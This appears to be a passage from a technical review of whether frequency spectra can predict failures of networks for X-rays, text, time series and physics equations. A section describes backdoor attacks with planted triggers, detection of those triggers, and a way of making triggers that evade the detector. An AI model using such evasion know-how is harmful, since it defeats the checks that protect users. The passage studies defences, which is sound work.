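| Condition | PadChest (all / outliers) | MIMIC-CXR (all / outliers) | NIH (all / outliers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.848 / 0.776 | 0.765 / 0.575 | 0.793 / 0.772 |
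| Atelectasis | 0.888 / 0.931 | 0.739 / 0.530 | 0.778 / 0.737 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.920 / 0.956 | 0.787 / 0.660 | 0.835 / 0.645 |

The classifier did worse on the outliers in seven of the nine cases, and its performance on atelectasis in MIMIC-CXR fell almost to chance. But in two PadChest cases the outliers were easier than the other images, so an unusual spectrum doesn't always mean the classifier is likely to be wrong. A developer can find the clusters without labels but needs labelled examples to learn which ones are difficult.

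On average, AUROC was 0.086 lower for the spectral outliers than for the full datasets, compared with 0.025 and 0.032 lower for outliers chosen by two established detection methods. On held-out images from CheXpert, the dataset the classifier was trained on, the spectral outliers were not much harder to classify than other images. Spectral scores therefore seem most useful as a warning when a hospital receives a classifier trained elsewhere.

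### Is it just the hospital?

A hospital's equipment and image processing affect the spectra of its X-rays, so the clusters in the pooled test may partly sort images by hospital. The classifier's performance also differs between hospitals, with an AUROC for pleural effusion of 0.920 on PadChest and 0.787 on MIMIC-CXR. If the clusters only separated these two datasets, the classifier's performance would still differ between clusters, and a developer could get the same warning from knowing which hospital an X-ray came from.

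The random groups do not rule this out, because they match the clusters in size and diagnosis but not in the mix of hospitals. A better control would shuffle images between clusters only within each hospital. If the spread were still larger in the original clusters than in the shuffled ones, the spectrum must contain information beyond the hospital's identity.

The outlier results are better evidence because they come from within single datasets. Performance also varied between the larger clusters in each dataset. The hospital's identity therefore cannot fully explain the results, though one hospital can have several machines, and staff may use a portable one for the sickest patients.

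Halimi and colleagues checked whether they could find the same weakness for pleural effusion in the NIH data by grouping patients using recorded information. AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.863 in every group when they divided patients by age, sex or X-ray direction, but 0.645 for the spectral outliers. This was one of the largest drops, but for consolidation in the same dataset, the outliers' AUROC was only 0.021 below the average.

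Small groups also give uncertain results. If an outlier group contained 30 images, half of them with the condition, an AUROC of 0.83 would have a standard error of about 0.08. A drop of 0.02 could then easily be due to chance, but a drop of 0.19 would be hard to explain that way.

### Detecting planted triggers

Spectra have worked best for finding deliberately planted faults. In a backdoor attack, an attacker trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. For example, a small white square on a stop sign might make the network report a different sign. The network classifies other images normally, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem.

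In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on the frequency spectra of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or faint copies of other pictures. The detector caught 98.5% of images with triggers on average, although none of the triggers tested appeared in its training data. It depends on triggers leaving high-frequency artefacts, and the team also showed how to make triggers without them.

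With the Fourier-like transform, the detector caught 90.5% of CIFAR-10 images with a white-square trigger, while one that used the pixels directly caught 1.4%. But the transform-based detector examines only the image, so it cannot show whether a network has a backdoor. It is also designed to find something an attacker added, whereas shortcuts and non-robust features are already present in ordinary images.

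The 98.5% figure does not include false alarms, but the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the other results. Half of each test set was clean, so overall accuracy is the average of the share of triggers caught and the share of clean images passed. For one trigger on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.99% of the triggers, and its overall accuracy was 98.85%. It therefore passed $2 \times 98.85 - 99.99 = 97.7\%$ of the clean images and raised false alarms on about 2%. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the false-alarm rate was about 12%.

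The detector raised many more false alarms on a different dataset. When Zeng and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 detector on traffic signs without adjustment, it still caught at least 96% of each kind of trigger, but it also flagged about 63% of the clean images. Further training on 200 traffic-sign images, half of them altered, reduced the false alarm rate to about 17%, but it also reduced detection of one trigger, a faint overlay of another picture, from 96% to 46%.

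### How often an alarm is right

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common the fault is. If a share $\pi$ of cases are bad, and the alarm catches a share $s$ of these and goes off for a share $q$ of the good ones, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)q}.$$

Suppose 5% of cases are bad, and an alarm catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are bad and the alarm catches 40. It also goes off for 95 of the 950 good cases. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are right.

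Catching more of the bad cases would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the alarm caught all 50, that share would be only 34%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 4% would raise it to 51%, even if the alarm caught no more bad cases. When faults are rare, a developer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate first.

The X-ray study and the comparisons between networks do not set an alarm threshold, so this calculation is not yet possible for them. Their correlations and differences in AUROC can identify promising measurements, but a hospital would also need to know how many X-rays it would have to recheck for each error caught.

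Balanced test sets make the trigger detector look more reliable than it would be in use. On CIFAR-10, about 98% of its alarms are correct when half of the images contain a trigger, but only about 30% would be correct if 1% of the images contained one. With triggers in 1% of images, about 8% of alarms would be correct at the false-alarm rate on traffic signs, and less than 2% would be correct for the detector moved from CIFAR-10 without adjustment.

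## Applying frequency analysis to text, time series and audio

Image filters and heat maps work because brightness is a quantity that can change slightly, so adding a small wave to a photograph gives another photograph. A language model receives text as a list of tokens, and each token's number is only a label. If "cat" were token 500 and "the" were token 501, adding 1 to "cat" would give "the", and adding 0.5 would give a number that matches no token. Renumbering the vocabulary would change the Fourier transform of a sentence's token numbers even though the text stayed the same.

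A developer could add a wave to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but the result would rarely match any text a user could type. Networks that learn modular addition do contain waves, but these come from the arithmetic rather than from the numbers assigned to tokens.

### Frequency for functions of bits

The nearest substitute starts from yes-or-no facts about a text, such as whether it contains a certain word. Functions of such bits have a Fourier expansion of their own. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, write each bit as +1 or −1 and use products of bits in place of sines and cosines:

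$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of inputs. The number of inputs in a set is its degree, which takes the place of frequency. Degree is a kind of function frequency because it describes how the output depends on the inputs, not how anything varies along the sentence.

Take the majority of three bits, which returns whichever value at least two of them share:

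$$\text{maj}(x) = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3) - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

For (1, 1, −1) this gives ½ + ½ = 1. Each of the four coefficients squares to ¼, so three-quarters of the function's weight is at degree 1 and one-quarter is at degree 3.

Average sensitivity is the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output. It equals the average degree, weighted by the squared coefficients:

$$I[f] = \sum_S |S|\, \hat f_S^2.$$

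For majority-of-three this is 3 × ¼ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5. Counting flips gives the same answer. No single flip changes the result for the two unanimous inputs, and two of the three possible flips change it for each of the other six, so 12 flips change the result across 8 inputs, an average of 1.5. Parity, which indicates whether the number of ones is even or odd, is a single product of all $n$ bits. Every flip changes it, so its sensitivity is $n$, the highest possible.

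*SPEX* (2025) applies the expansion to real text by masking words. Each of the six words in "Her acting never fails to impress" can be kept or masked, which gives 64 versions, so the model's output is a function of six bits. A degree-2 term for "never" and "fails" measures how much the pair affects the output beyond the two words' separate effects. The resulting spectra are sparse and of low degree, so a few small groups of words account for most of the output. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cites similar evidence for transformers in general. However, each spectrum describes only one sentence, and a heavily masked sentence may be as unlike a language model's training data as a filtered photograph is unlike an image classifier's.

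### Why transformers favour insensitive functions

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. Sensitivity was first measured in networks with random weights, mostly on 20-bit strings. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers computed much less sensitive functions than LSTMs. With the starting weights developers normally use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was lower.

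They then trained both designs to fit random labels on 1,000 strings of 40 bits. Sensitivity rose gradually as the networks learned, and the transformers ended at a much lower value. This gradual rise is the counterpart of spectral bias for functions of bits. But sensitivity also rose when the networks learned to classify the sentiment of real reviews, so a rise is not by itself a sign of memorization.

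The preference can be useful. When the correct rule depended on only a few bits and 10% of the training labels were wrong, transformers still generalized almost perfectly, whereas LSTMs fitted the wrong labels.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the bias in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They count the inputs whose output stays the same when any single bit is flipped. For long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has many of these, and the guaranteed number grows as a power of the input length. Parity has none, so random weights essentially never produce it. A function chosen at random has at least one such input only about 63% of the time, so the result can't be explained just by most functions being insensitive.

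The proof covers random weights, and the evidence for trained networks is experimental. Transformers trained on parity never reached the right sensitivities, while those trained on majority did. The theorem also excludes the rule "copy the first bit" for very long inputs, yet transformers learned it reliably at practical lengths. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model will avoid rules that depend on a single word.

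### Disturbing every input at once

Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity is a poor summary of a language model, partly because it changes one token at a time and does not extend naturally to real-valued inputs. They propose noise stability, which compares the outputs for an input $X$ and a copy $Y$ in which every coordinate is noisy. For bits, with a correlation of $\rho$ between each bit and its noisy copy, it is

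$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)] = \sum_S \rho^{|S|} \hat f_S^2.$$

Flipping each bit with 5% probability gives $\rho = 0.9$. The stability is then 0.9 for a rule that copies one bit, 0.86 for majority-of-three and 0.12 for the parity of 20 bits. The noise therefore leaves their answers unchanged 95%, 93% and 56% of the time, respectively.

High stability limits how much weight a function can have at high degrees. If a share $W$ of the weight is at degree 15 or above, noise with $\rho = 0.9$ removes at least $W(1-0.9^{15})$ of the total weight. A function that keeps 99% of its weight under this noise can therefore have at most 1.3% of it at those degrees. Haris and colleagues found that this kind of bound was tighter than the one from average sensitivity for four language models, by a factor of 2 for BERT and almost 10 for RoBERTa.

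They also measured how strongly each of 256 tokens influenced the output of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa. Between 5 and 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half of it. The first and last tokens had the most influence.

A training penalty based on noise stability shortened the time to generalization by about 35% on algorithmic tasks and 75% on next-token prediction. This is evidence that the measure is useful in training, but the experiments did not test whether its value predicts failure.

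### The telltale word

Suppose a classifier labels a customer's message as a complaint whenever it contains the word "refund". If $x_1$ records whether the word is present, the classifier computes $f = x_1$. This function has degree 1, the lowest frequency short of a constant. Its average sensitivity is also 1, the minimum for a rule that gives its two answers equally often, and its noise stability is the highest such a rule can have. A warning based on high frequencies would therefore rank this shortcut among the safest rules a network could learn.

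Measuring each word's influence separately is more promising, because it would show that "refund" alone decides the answer. But the measurements on language models suggest that a few tokens dominate even in ordinary use, so using concentrated influence as the only warning sign would cause many false alarms. Someone would still have to judge whether the dominant word is a good reason for the answer.

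Average sensitivity can also miss memorization. Suppose a function of 20 bits returns the same answer for every input except one. Flipping any bit of that input changes the answer, as does flipping one particular bit in each of the 20 inputs that differ from it by a single bit. Averaged over all of the roughly one million possible inputs, the sensitivity is still only 0.00004. As with photographs, we have to measure sensitivity near the memorized example.

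A network can even fail because its rule is too simple. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs with some wrong bits but correct labels, then tested them on clean inputs. For example, suppose the true answer is 1 only if two bits are both 1, and each bit flips with a probability of 30%. Applying the true rule to the noisy bits gives the right answer 74.5% of the time, while always answering 0 is right 75% of the time. A developer who checks the network on equally noisy data would therefore prefer the constant rule, even though it is still right only 75% of the time on clean inputs, where the true rule is always right.

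Peters and colleagues tested 3,200 random rules that each depended on five to eight bits. In every case, the most accurate rule for noisy inputs was no more sensitive than the true rule. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy validation data, with little overfitting, but usually failed to learn the true rule.

In those tests, the simpler rule was also more accurate than the true rule on noisy data, so the team built a case in which the two were almost equally accurate and differed mainly in sensitivity. Transformers still moved towards the simpler rule. They could learn the true one when the team added a penalty for low sensitivity, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. In this case, high sensitivity would have shown that a model had learned the true rule. The shift towards the simpler rule requires a lot of noise, perhaps more than natural data contain.

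### Forecasting models and slow patterns

Temperatures, heart signals and sound recordings have frequencies because each is a series of values measured over time. A signal's frequency is how fast it varies, and it is the direct counterpart of frequency in an image. A developer can filter a recording, add a wave to it or transform a gradient into its frequencies, just as with a photograph.

As with images, a high signal frequency does not imply a high function frequency. For example, a linear rule that repeats the value from two steps earlier perfectly predicts 1, −1, 1, −1, the fastest possible series.

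In *FreIE*, Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of ten forecasting models on readings from an electricity transformer. They divided the spectrum into the lowest 10% of frequencies, the next 40% and the highest 50%. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Error at low frequencies | Error at middle frequencies | Error at high frequencies | Mean squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
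| FITS | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| TimesNet | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| DLinear | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| FreTS | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.51 | 0.35 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that every model except TimesNet favours low frequencies, but FreTS is also an exception, since it did best at middle frequencies. DLinear and FITS contain no activation functions, so theories that derive spectral bias from activation functions cannot explain their results. The data is a likelier cause, because linear models learn the strongest patterns first, and those are often low-frequency.

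A large error at high frequencies isn't necessarily a fault, because fast variation in a series may be noise that no model could predict. Of the ten models, TimesNet had by far the lowest high-frequency error but only the fourth-best forecasts, and Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the fast variation.

A model's design can hide fast variation that matters. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on large, general collections of time series. Many of these models group consecutive readings into patches before processing them. The team tested two versions of one such model, Chronos-Bolt, on signals that combined a slow wave and a fast one. The version with patches of 16 readings largely missed the fast wave, while the one that took a single reading at a time could follow it.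 With large patches, the network represents slow and fast patterns in nearly separate directions, and its attention mechanism responds mostly to the slow ones.

Of the tests used outside images, this one is most like the Fourier heat map. It needs no labelled data because the developer makes the signals and knows how they continue. A developer could use it before release to check whether a model will miss fast changes, though whether this matters depends on the series the model will forecast.

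### Reliability scores for time series

A spectrum might also help users decide whether to trust a single prediction, as with the X-rays. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) tried this with time-series classifiers in *Beyond Output-Space Calibration*. They describe each series with 20 numbers, including the energy in eight frequency bands, how evenly the energy is spread, and how far a few strong waves dominate. A simple statistical model, trained on held-out labelled examples, combines these numbers with the classifier's confidence to estimate the probability that the prediction is right.

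The team tested eight datasets and eight network designs. Their main measure is the AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. They report that it rose from 0.693 with the classifier's confidence alone to 0.779 with the spectral score, but their breakdown by network design doesn't support the 0.779. The spectral score's best result for any design was 0.733, and its average across the designs was about 0.68, slightly below plain confidence. It did worse than plain confidence for six of the eight designs.

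The results for individual datasets are more favourable, with improvements on six of eight. The largest was on FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings, where the measure rose from 0.730 to 0.859, compared with 0.735 for the best method without a spectrum. On SelfRegulationSCP1, a set of brain recordings (EEG), the measure rose from 0.567 to 0.671, but rescaling the classifier's probabilities gave the same value, so the spectrum gave no additional improvement there.

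Despite its better ranking, the spectral score also gave a larger share of the wrong predictions a score above 0.9 than the ordinary confidence did on six of the eight datasets. A hospital that automatically accepted predictions scoring above 0.9 would therefore let more errors through. Cenacchi and colleagues recommend using the spectral score only where it passes a check on held-out data, and the ordinary confidence otherwise. With this rule, they report a ranking measure of 0.786 and fewer confident errors overall.

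### A shortcut at one moment

Cenacchi and colleagues expect their score to fail when brief events decide the class. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) created an extreme case of this by adding a small spike at one fixed point to every training series of one class. They left the test series unchanged. On GunPoint, a two-class set of recorded hand movements, a ResNet's accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, about the same as guessing. The spike clearly affected networks on at least 24 of 40 datasets.

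A lone spike spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so no band stands out. In a series of 150 points, the length used in GunPoint, a spike of height 1 adds a component of magnitude 1 to the Fourier transform at every frequency, while a sine wave of the same height adds one of magnitude 75 at its own frequency. Moving the spike changes only the phases of these components, so the power spectrum doesn't show where the spike is. In a very smooth series, a spike would add visible energy at high frequencies, but ordinary noise would too.

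The network's gradient has the same problem. If the output depends on one moment, the gradient is also a spike, and its Fourier transform has equal magnitude at every frequency. A plot of the network's sensitivity by frequency would show no preference for any band.

Ibarra and colleagues detect the shortcut without a spectrum. For each time $t$, they average the gradient of the loss over all training series in a class and take its size $\delta_t$. Their score is the largest value's share of the total:

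$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_t \delta_t}{\sum_t \delta_t}.$$

With a threshold of 0.15, the score detected 19 of the 24 planted spikes and raised no alarms for networks trained on the unaltered data, though one of those networks scored 0.146. That network's series had only 24 points, and a single point makes up a larger share of a short series, so a fixed threshold is hard to justify. One of the five missed spikes was in Epilepsy2, a set of EEG recordings.

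The same reasoning applies to sound. If every recording of a faulty machine came from a room with an electrical hum, a classifier could learn the hum, and removing that narrow band would expose the shortcut. If the microphone instead clicked at the start of each recording, removing any one band would leave most of the click, so a developer would need to look at the signal in time as well as frequency.

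### Networks that solve physics equations

Operator networks turn one function into another, such as the initial temperature along a rod into the temperature an hour later. Engineers use them as fast substitutes for numerical solvers. *Spectral Audit of In-Context Operator Networks* (Gao, Yang and Karniadakis, 2026) studies networks that receive five solved examples of an equation and must apply the same equation to a new input. The audit calculates how adding a small wave of each frequency to that input would change the output, and compares the strength and phase of this response with those of the true equation.

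The simplest equation tested moves a shape sideways at constant speed, so every wave should keep its strength and change only its phase. If a network gets the distance wrong by 1% of the domain, the phase is off by 3.6 degrees for each cycle the wave completes across the domain, or about 14 degrees at 4 cycles and 58 degrees at 16. A network can therefore preserve the strength of a high-frequency wave and still put it in the wrong place.

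The team trained one network on inputs with up to 8 cycles and another on inputs with up to 16. The first network no longer produced the right phases beyond 8 cycles. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss of response outside the training range to spectral bias, but a simpler explanation is that no training input contained those frequencies. In the linear calculation by Ainslie and colleagues, a network learns nothing about a wave that is missing from its inputs, however long it trains.

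Ordinary accuracy can hide such a fault because fast waves were weak in these inputs. A network that lost the 16-cycle wave but handled everything else perfectly would have a typical relative error of only about 5%. Ordinary error did reveal the first network's problem once the test inputs included the missing frequencies. The audit also showed what had gone wrong and at which frequencies. However, it required the true equation's response, which developers have for many physics problems but not for photographs or text.

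Perrone, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap between accuracy and frequency response in *Correcting Neural Operator Spectral Bias via Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Sparse Observations*. Their operator network predicted how elastic waves travel through a solid, but it systematically weakened the high frequencies. A standard way of combining its predictions with sensor readings improved accuracy at individual points but left the high frequencies almost as weak as before. The weakening nearly disappeared when they accounted for how the network's errors varied with frequency.

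The order in which these networks learn frequencies can depend on the loss function. *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (2025) compared loss functions on waves with 1, 6 and 36 cycles. The 36-cycle error fell last with an ordinary regression loss, but first with a loss that measures how badly the output violates the equation. The second loss contains derivatives, and taking the second derivative of a wave multiplies its amplitude by the square of its frequency, so a 36-cycle error counts 1,296 times as much as an equal 1-cycle error even before squaring. Spectral bias also doesn't explain every failure. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found that networks underfitted high frequencies, but that this could not explain why they overfitted one equation more than others.

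Some of this work is "spectral" only because it uses eigenvalues. Ainslie and colleagues found that a trained network's remaining error lies along the slow eigenvectors of the matrix that governs training. If those eigenvectors are waves, the error appears at particular frequencies. In ordinary dense networks, each eigenvector mixes many waves, which explains why those networks had about the same error at every frequency. A Fourier spectrum of their error would not show which directions the network was learning slowly.

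Dong and Cheng (2026) come closest to forecasting failure, in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*. They use the eigenvalues of the physics equation. In the simplest case, solving the equation exactly means dividing each component of the input by its eigenvalue $\lambda$, while the network multiplies it by a learned factor $h(\lambda)$. If $\lambda = 4$ and the network has learned 0.20 instead of 0.25, the error is 0.05 for an input component of strength 1 and 0.5 for strength 10. A developer can calculate this error for a new input without knowing the solution.

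In four controlled experiments, the score consistently predicted the error on shifted inputs, where overall measures could mislead. The method works because the equation fixes the correct factor for every eigenvalue and the network has a matching structure. Image classifiers and language models have no known equation that gives the correct factors, so these results are not evidence that a Fourier spectrum could predict their failures.
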